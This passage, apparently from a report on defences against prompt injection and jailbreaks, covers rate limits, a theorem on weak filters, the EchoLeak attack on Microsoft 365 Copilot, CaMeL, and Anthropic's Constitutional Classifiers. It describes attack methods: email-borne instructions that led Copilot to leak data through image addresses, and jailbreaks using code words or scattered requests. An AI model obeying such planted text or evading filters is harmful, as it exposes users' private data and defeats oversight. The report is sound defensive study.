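Neither set of experiments tested a limit on attempts as a defence, but a website can impose one. The *BrowseSafe++* results suggest that limits and detectors work better together. Allowing 8 attempts instead of 64 would have lowered the attacker's success by 15 percentage points without the detector and by 24 points with it. Even so, an attacker with eight attempts would have succeeded on most tasks, so a limit has to be very low to give much protection on its own.

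Attackers can also work around a limit once they know how it operates. If the limit is five suspicious messages within ten minutes, as in the earlier example, an attacker who sends four every ten minutes never triggers it and can make 100 attempts in about four hours. Messages that get past the detector but fail to manipulate the model don't count towards the limit. An additional daily limit on suspicious messages would help against the slow attacker, but not against one who uses many network addresses.

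A ban forces the attacker to get a new account. If the shop closes an account after five suspicious messages, and each message has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has about a 10% chance per account and would need about ten accounts on average. This is no obstacle if anyone can open the chat without signing in, but it is a considerable one if the shop offers refunds only to customers with a confirmed order and a payment card.

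The shop can also ban harmless customers. A customer who writes in an unusual way may set off the detector repeatedly, and a filter that rescans the whole conversation can count the same message several times. Five false alarms in one conversation can therefore happen more often than they would if the errors were independent, when a false-positive rate of 1% would make them extremely rare. The shop should count each message once and have someone read the messages before closing an account.

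An operator can estimate a suitable limit from old attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) does this with prompts from a game in which players try to extract a secret from a language model. For each session in which the player eventually succeeded, the researchers ran all the prompts through several detectors and counted how many each detector would have blocked. From these counts they calculated how many successful players a limit would have stopped, and they used false-positive rates to estimate how it would affect ordinary users. The method can't account for players who would have changed their approach after a warning, so it probably makes limits look somewhat more effective than they are.

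Limits on the chat don't affect someone who attacks through product reviews. The shop would have to limit how many reviews an account can post, or keep new reviews away from the chatbot until someone has checked them.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, a filter with much less computing power than the model can't always distinguish hostile prompts from innocent ones, however well it is trained. The proof relies on assumptions from cryptography. They presented a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), at a peer-reviewed conference. The detectors in the experiments above might still have failed because their developers hadn't trained them well enough.

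The theorem starts with any language model *M*, which takes *t* steps to produce a token, and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. It also assumes that harmful requests are rare among all possible requests. It then guarantees that someone could construct a modified model *M*′ and a source of hostile prompts with three properties:

- *M*′ almost always answers innocent prompts exactly as *M* does.
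- The hostile prompts get *M*′ to produce the harmful content.
- No filter that takes far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps can tell the hostile prompts from innocent ones much better than by guessing.

Here *ε* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *ε* were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps. The theorem therefore requires a very large gap between the filter's computation and the model's, and as stated it doesn't necessarily cover a filter that does a hundredth of the model's work.

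The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps that have to happen one after another. Their version uses repeated squaring. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, say 3 and 11, to get 33. The solver starts with 2 and squares it five times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33:

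2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31 → 4

Squaring 2 five times gives 2^32, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33. The creator, who has the two primes, 3 and 11, can replace the exponent 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. Dividing 2^12 by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4.

The shortcut saves no work in such a small example. But if the puzzle requires a trillion squarings and the product of the primes has 600 digits, the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe that nobody can avoid the long calculation without the primes, even with many processors, but they haven't proved it. Others have since built time-lock puzzles from different mathematical problems, so the theorem would still hold if someone found a shortcut for this one.

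In the proof, each hostile prompt looks like an innocent one but contains an instruction locked in a puzzle. The modified model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have enough time even to detect the puzzle.

### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem proves that for every model there is a modified version that a weak filter can't protect, not that weak filters fail for every model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make the same point in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT lecture by Gluch. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as holding for any filter-based system. But the theorem doesn't imply that an honestly trained model already in use is open to this attack, because the attack needs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it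 finds in them.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they note that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The result is most relevant to a company that runs a model it has no reason to trust. If the lamp shop downloaded a model from an unknown developer, a filter that uses little computing power couldn't guarantee that the model had no hidden mode. An attacker wouldn't need a secret password to trigger that mode, since any user could create a suitable puzzle.

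The theorem also doesn't establish what a more powerful filter could do. Ball and colleagues conclude that a company must devote at least as much computing power to safety as to capability, but haven't proved that this would be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an equally powerful filter might still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activations either.

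A second theorem concerns filters that check replies. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but only where the harm is very hard to recognise from the reply itself. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers. The theorem does not rule out a working filter where harm is easy to recognise, as with a racial slur or an unencoded password.

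Neither theorem predicts how often ordinary attackers will succeed. A filter could miss a few specially constructed prompts and still stop nearly every attack that people send to a shop. Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments in which disguised requests got past two real filters more often than plain ones. But those disguises were simple encodings, unlike a normal customer's message, so a filter could flag the encoding itself. Many of the texts that beat the four detectors in the test by Nasr and colleagues were in plain English, with no puzzle to solve. A filter with more computing power, or more information about what the user had asked for, might have recognised some of them.

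## An attack that passed a deployed filter: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, found an indirect prompt injection that worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. Microsoft had protected it with an injection classifier and several other controls, but the attack got past them all. Aim called the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

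### From an email to a leak

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that begins with an email from outside the company. The email looks like ordinary business text but contains instructions meant for Copilot. The recipient doesn't have to open it. When she later asks Copilot a question about her work, it searches her mailbox and files for relevant material. If the search returns the email, the model receives it in the same prompt as the company's internal documents.

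The model then follows the email's instructions to pick out sensitive information from the prompt and write it into a web address in its answer. Browsers load some addresses, such as those of images, without a click, so displaying the answer is enough to send the information to the attacker.

"Zero-click" therefore means that the employee doesn't click on anything, though she has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Aim's test email came up for questions on various subjects. The attacker could get only what was in the model's context, which included the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved. That is much less than everything the employee can read, but Copilot retrieves what is relevant to the question, so if she asked about a planned merger, the merger papers would be in the prompt beside the attacker's email.

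Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. Willison (2025) considers it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main novelty seems to be that the victim didn't have to click a link, which the earlier attacks commonly required.

### The controls that failed

| Control | Purpose | Type |
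|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt injection classifier (XPIA) | Keep hidden instructions from reaching the model | Trained detector |
| Link redaction | Remove links to outside sites from answers | Fixed rule |
| Content security policy | Limit the sites from which the browser loads images | Fixed rule |
| Source references | Show the employee which emails and files an answer used | Model's own behaviour |

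Ravia considers an email like Aim's inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and says there are few good collections of realistic injections for training a classifier. Work email is also full of legitimate instructions to collect, summarise or send things, and a stricter classifier would flag those too.

The link and image rules, which don't estimate probabilities, also failed, because they had gaps. Such gaps are easier to fix than a classifier's misses, because developers can close a known gap and check that it stays closed, whereas a classifier retrained on one attack may still miss a reworded version of it.

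Having several controls also helped less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked, and when one control stopped them, they looked for a way around it. If three controls each independently stopped 90% of attacks, only 1 in 1,000 would pass all three, but that calculation applies to an attacker who sends the same email to many companies.

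### Were customers affected?

Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers, and that customers didn't need to do anything (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim didn't know of any victims either. Microsoft's advisory reported no attacks outside the research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

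This is probably right, but it rests mostly on Microsoft's word, since outsiders can't search Copilot's logs. A lack of customer complaints would prove little because, as Reddy and Gujral point out, the victim of a successful attack would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

The repair took five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. Gruss called that very long for such a flaw and said it was partly because the attack was of a new kind, which the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

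Microsoft didn't specify in its statement to Fortune what it had changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts. In June 2026 Microsoft published another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as command injection, the same category as EchoLeak, but the short description doesn't show how similar the two attacks were.

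### Why a filter on web requests would miss the instruction

Like the planted lamp review, EchoLeak's instruction would have bypassed a filter on browser requests. It arrived by email, and Copilot later fetched it from the mailbox over connections between Microsoft's systems.

The browser sent only the employee's question, which might have been "What's the status of the Hamburg project?" Even a perfect injection detector would let this harmless question through. Her browser then sent the stolen data in a separate request, and a proxy in front of Copilot wouldn't receive that request if it went to another address. The proxy could have stopped the leak only by inspecting Copilot's answer for suspicious addresses before the browser displayed it.

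Other planted instructions do pass through the user's browser. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a visitor clicks one, an assistant opens with a prepared prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A filter on incoming requests could detect these prompts only if it scanned the web address that carries them as well as the request body.

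### Where the checks would have to go

A company that wanted to catch attacks like EchoLeak would need checks at several points inside the application.

| Point | What to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved emails and documents | Hidden instructions; whether the author is an outsider | Harmless documents also contain instructions |
| Tool results, such as web pages | Hidden instructions | A trusted tool can return an attacker's text |
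| Tool calls | Whether the user's request requires the action; what data it sends | The application needs to know the user's intention |
| Links and images in the answer | Whether the address is on an approved list | Many useful answers contain outside links |
| Text saved to the assistant's memory | Instructions that would affect later conversations | The harm may appear weeks later |

Inspecting the contents of tool calls won't always catch a leak. Microsoft (2025) describes covert channels, in which an attacker learns something from whether the model calls a tool at all. For example, if an attacker can see whether a chatbot has opened a support ticket, a ticket can mean "yes" and no ticket "no". Twenty such signals could distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20 = 1,048,576), even if no ticket contained private data.

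### Prompt Shields for documents

Microsoft sells developers a detector, Prompt Shields, for the first two points in the table. It is a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages. One part checks what the user types, and the other, Prompt Shields for documents, looks for instructions in emails, web pages and other material that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Microsoft says it also internally uses the techniques it sells, so Prompt Shields may be related to the classifier that missed Aim's email.

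The document detector covers attempts to gather or delete data, commit fraud, spread malware, falsify information, gain access to other systems, or make the model unusable. In one of Microsoft's examples, a document contains an instruction to announce on the company blog that the company's security has been breached. A message that apologises for a late reply and includes a link counts as harmless.

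The developer can set the detector to scan the user's input, tool results, or both, and to block attacks or only annotate them. The detector's output has one field for whether it found an attack and another for whether it filtered the text, so if it only annotates, the application has to act on the first field itself.

Developers can easily leave a gap here, for instance by scanning only the customer's input when a search tool also fetches the lamp shop's reviews. Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources to reduce false alarms. Anyone can send email to an employee's mailbox, even though it might seem like a trusted source.

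Microsoft's guide to the feature includes no detection or false-positive rates, so an operator would need to test the feature on genuine documents, including ones with many instructions, such as manuals and project plans.

Another option, Spotlighting, marks documents as less trustworthy before the model reads them. Prompt Shields does this by converting the text to base64, an encoding that represents every three bytes as four characters. The system prompt tells the model to decode the document but not to follow any instructions in it. The encoding makes documents at least a third longer in characters and uses more tokens, so a long document may no longer fit in the model's context window. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its replies, which confuses users. Spotlighting is still a preview feature and is off by default. It can make injections less likely to work, but adaptive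 attackers beat a version of it in the test of twelve defences.

### Limiting what a missed attack can do

Since detectors will miss some attacks, the usual advice is to design the application so that a missed attack does little harm. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. If so, the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

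Least privilege, giving a system only the access its task requires, can limit that worst case. The lamp shop's server could restrict the refund tool to the signed-in customer's own orders and cap each refund at what she paid. Someone who completely controlled the chatbot still couldn't refund a stranger's order to himself. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also recommends granting privileges only when an agent needs them and removing them after each use. Least privilege helps less with an assistant like Copilot, whose purpose is to search nearly everything the employee can read, but a company can still use sensitivity labels to block it from reading particular files.

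The application can also separate untrusted text from sensitive tools and data. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot would lose access to internal files once it retrieved an outsider's email, so EchoLeak could not have exposed them. But Copilot also couldn't tell an employee whether a customer's emailed complaint was justified under the contract, because it would need both the email and an internal document to answer.

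Fixed rules on outgoing data block routes an attacker could use to send stolen data out. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", because a system with all three is open to this kind of theft. Copilot can hardly do without the first two, so the third is the natural one to remove. Microsoft now blocks several known routes, including certain untrusted links. Like an exact-match filter for secrets, such a rule works whatever the attacker's wording, but EchoLeak shows that it protects only the routes it covers.

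Finally, the application can ask a person to approve risky actions. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Approval works well when the user can see what is wrong, such as an unfamiliar recipient. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because displaying the answer was enough to leak the data, with no action to approve. People who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may also stop reading the requests.

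### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL. David C cites the paper as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

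Suppose an employee at the lamp shop asks an assistant to send the latest supplier invoice to the address in the accountant's last email. The planning model receives only this request, not the email or the invoice, and writes a short program, here in simplified form:

```python
message = latest_email(sender="accountant")
address = extract("address for invoices", message)
invoice = find_file("latest supplier invoice")
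send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

An interpreter, a program that runs the code line by line, fetches the email. The `extract` step calls the second model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. It reads the email and returns an address. If the email contains an instruction to delete the shop's files, the instruction can't take effect, because the plan has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model can't add one.

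An attacker could still tamper with the data. If the email is forged, the quarantined model may return a fraudster's address, and the program would send the invoice there without any change to its steps. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address's label shows that it came from an email, and the invoice's label lists the people with access to it. When the program combines values, the result keeps the restrictions of all of them.

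Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy written in ordinary code. The shop's policy might allow an internal file to be sent only to people who already have access to it. The fraudster doesn't have access, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the employee to approve it. The check doesn't use a model, so the email's wording can't influence it.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Meta used for LlamaFirewall. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, because it has to write the program and sometimes correct it.

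The design doesn't suit some tasks. For example, if the employee asks the assistant to do everything on a list that a colleague sent, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the list, which is untrusted text.

"Provable" here means only that the interpreter guarantees no tool call breaks the policy, and somebody still has to write a correct policy for every tool. If a policy is too strict, the employee gets constant approval requests. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. If a planted lamp review gives a fraudster's telephone number as the shop's support line, the quarantined model may include the number in a summary without any tool call breaking the policy. To stop a leak like EchoLeak's, the developers would also have to treat displaying a link or image as sending data out, and apply the policy there.

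### British and OWASP guidance

David C's December 2025 guidance for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends designs of this kind over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. It advises companies to manage prompt injection as a permanent risk, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. It also warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

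The guidance also recommends logging enough to notice an attack in progress, possibly including every tool call and everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls may be an early sign. Monitoring for these failures should work better for a company's own chatbot than for a widely sold assistant. Someone preparing an attack on Copilot can buy a subscription and make the failed attempts there, so the victim's logs contain only the version that works. Full logs also contain the personal data that other controls try to keep out of storage.

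OWASP reached similar conclusions in its 2026 list of risks to language model applications, published in August. Prompt injection is still first. Excessive agency, which means a model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the announcement that security must assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026). OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent is running.

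For the first time, OWASP compared its members' votes with records of real incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti that quotes the list at length, reports 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten based on incidents alone.

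OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may be true, but the count can't confirm it, because an attack that is rarely attempted would also produce few records. Some attacks may also go unnoticed, especially ones like EchoLeak, which leave the victim with a normal-looking answer. The case for prioritizing excessive agency is firmer, because it ranks high in both the votes and the incidents.

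## A filter built by the model's own developer: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Restricting a chatbot's tools and data doesn't help when the harm lies in the answer itself. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent needs only the text, so a filter has to stop the request or the reply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the strongest evidence that a filter can do this against determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that needs much less compute.

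Both target universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is far less useful, because an amateur would need correct answers to many questions in a row and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

### From written rules to training examples

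The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not write about. For chemical weapons, the forbidden items include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed items include common medications and high-school chemistry. Without the allowed items, a classifier could easily learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

Anthropic turns the list into training data in four steps:

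1. A language model without training to refuse writes questions about the items on both lists, and then harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model invents further attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions and answers from contractors.

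They then fine-tune language models on the result. If a new danger appears, they can change the list, generate new examples and retrain. In their experiments, larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of disguise generally improved detection.

### Checking the prompt and the reply

The input classifier checks the prompt and blocks harmful requests. It also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier checks only the reply and might miss harmful content in a coded one. The output classifier can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming contest, where people tried to break the system, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

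After each token of the reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. For example, a hypothetical reply about a poison might score 0.02 after a sentence on its history, 0.20 when it turns to equipment, and 0.85 at the first step of the method. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would stop the reply there. Because the filter checks the reply as it is generated, a harmless reply can stream normally. The classifier stores its calculations for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole reply each time.

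Each training example has one label for the whole reply, even if a harmful reply starts harmlessly. Training first treats the score at each token as a separate prediction, then gradually shifts to using the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the filter works in use, where a low score later can't restore a reply that the filter has already stopped.

### Two systems in the 2025 tests

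Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with people and a later, more practical system with automated attacks.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | All four kinds of weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | 5,681 attacks with techniques kept out of training |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% |
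| Effect on ordinary use | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic |

Participants in the first test could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model, or more than five in full detail. The 90% confidence interval for the estimated hours they spent is 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline figure is "over 3,000".

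However, no company could sell a chatbot that refuses 44% of its traffic, and a filter that strict will also stop many attacks. The later system's refusal rate was low enough to be practical, but the participants who spent thousands of hours testing the earlier system never attacked the later one.

The increase of 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. The later system also needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone.

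An accurate classifier offers little protection if the server doesn't stop a flagged reply in time. One report in the contest looked like a universal jailbreak but actually exploited an error in the surrounding software. The server had continued to send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them, or have the model reply in code words. Such a reply may look innocent unless it is read with the prompt that defines the code words.

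Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The change roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious attacks but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only about 10% of the traffic. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can be very sensitive. In the final design, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activations.

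| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier pair | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output pair | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* both report that testers found universal jailbreaks for earlier versions.

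If the earlier pair added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as it did in 2025, the final version would add less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain than this saving because testers found few serious attacks. If the final version were no better than the two-stage version, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding at most one serious attack in 198,000 queries. If it were no better than the earlier pair, the chance would be about 12%. Both calculations assume that each query has the same independent chance of success, which is only roughly true because testers learn as they go.

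Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the earlier pair in their table refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design. The final rate is still very low, since the filter would refuse 500 out of a million queries, and some of those refusals would be correct.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers in each of its layers. These activations represent what the model has worked out about the text so far, which may include the meaning of a disguised request. A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

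*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averages *z* over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't stop a reply. The second deals with harmful replies that start harmlessly. Suppose two replies share an opening sentence, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared sentence towards 0.5. Instead, the researchers weight the error at each token by e^*z*, divided by the sum of e^*z* over the whole reply. If *z* is −3,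 −2 and 4 at three tokens, the last gets more than 99% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two worked better than either alone because they made different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights using the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

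### What an outside proxy lacks

A reverse proxy in front of the lamp shop can't use a probe, because the activations exist only on the computers that run the model. A shop that ran an open model itself could train a probe, but would need examples of attacks and would probably have to retrain the probe each time it changed models.

The developer's classifier can also evaluate a reply in the context of the whole assembled prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation that a proxy may never receive.

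Account history can reveal someone who keeps rewording a blocked request, and it lets a developer give trusted customers more freedom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic would lose most of these advantages with the lamp shop's chatbot, because it would have an account for the shop but usually not for each customer.

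Security vendors can retrain their detectors too, and those with many customers may see a new attack early. But a model's developer can retrain the model and the filter together, and can build the filter from its newest models. For example, replacing the exchange classifier with one built from a newer Haiku model cut the classifier's cost to about a third of what it had been.

### Why weapons are easier to guard than refunds

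Hardly any ordinary user needs to know how to purify a nerve agent, so a filter can be strict on the subject without bothering many people. But a fraudulent refund request may use exactly the same words as an honest one. Even a modest widening of the filter's scope seems to increase wrongful refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapons instead of chemical weapons alone, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

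A weapon-maker also needs many good answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is:

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

This is only a rough illustration, since real steps aren't independent because a jailbreak that works for one may work for the next. Someone who wants a free lamp, however, has to succeed only once.

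Disguising a request can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Lower accuracy could hinder an attacker who wants instructions for a chemical process, which one wrong step could ruin, but not one who wants a chatbot to grant a refund, which doesn't depend on how well it reasons. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

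Cybersecurity is harder to filter than weapons because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards for cybersecurity and other risky subjects triggered in up to 5% of sessions, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When they triggered, an older, less capable model answered instead, so a false alarm did less harm than a refusal would have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says the classifiers still blocked some harmless requests because the company had chosen a wide safety margin.

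Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the earlier blocks were probably false alarms.

### Prompt injection in late 2026

The Constitutional Classifiers wouldn't have caught EchoLeak, because an instruction to copy company data into a web address has nothing to do with weapons. Developers also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October scores for the model, which were 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. If these are shares of attacks resisted, about 1 in 35 indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones. Indirect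 injection is the greater danger for an assistant that reads email and web pages.

Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. The two companies' results come from different tests, so they don't show whose model is safer. They also can't predict how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. In *BrowseSafe++*, such attackers succeeded far more often than the original injections did.

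### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats this pause as separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

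The pause hurts Anthropic, which makes the admission more credible than a vendor's claim that its filter works. A more capable model can give an attacker more help each time the filter misses a request, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next, even if the classifiers haven't become worse. Anthropic could lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but that would block more of the harmless requests it has been trying to let through.
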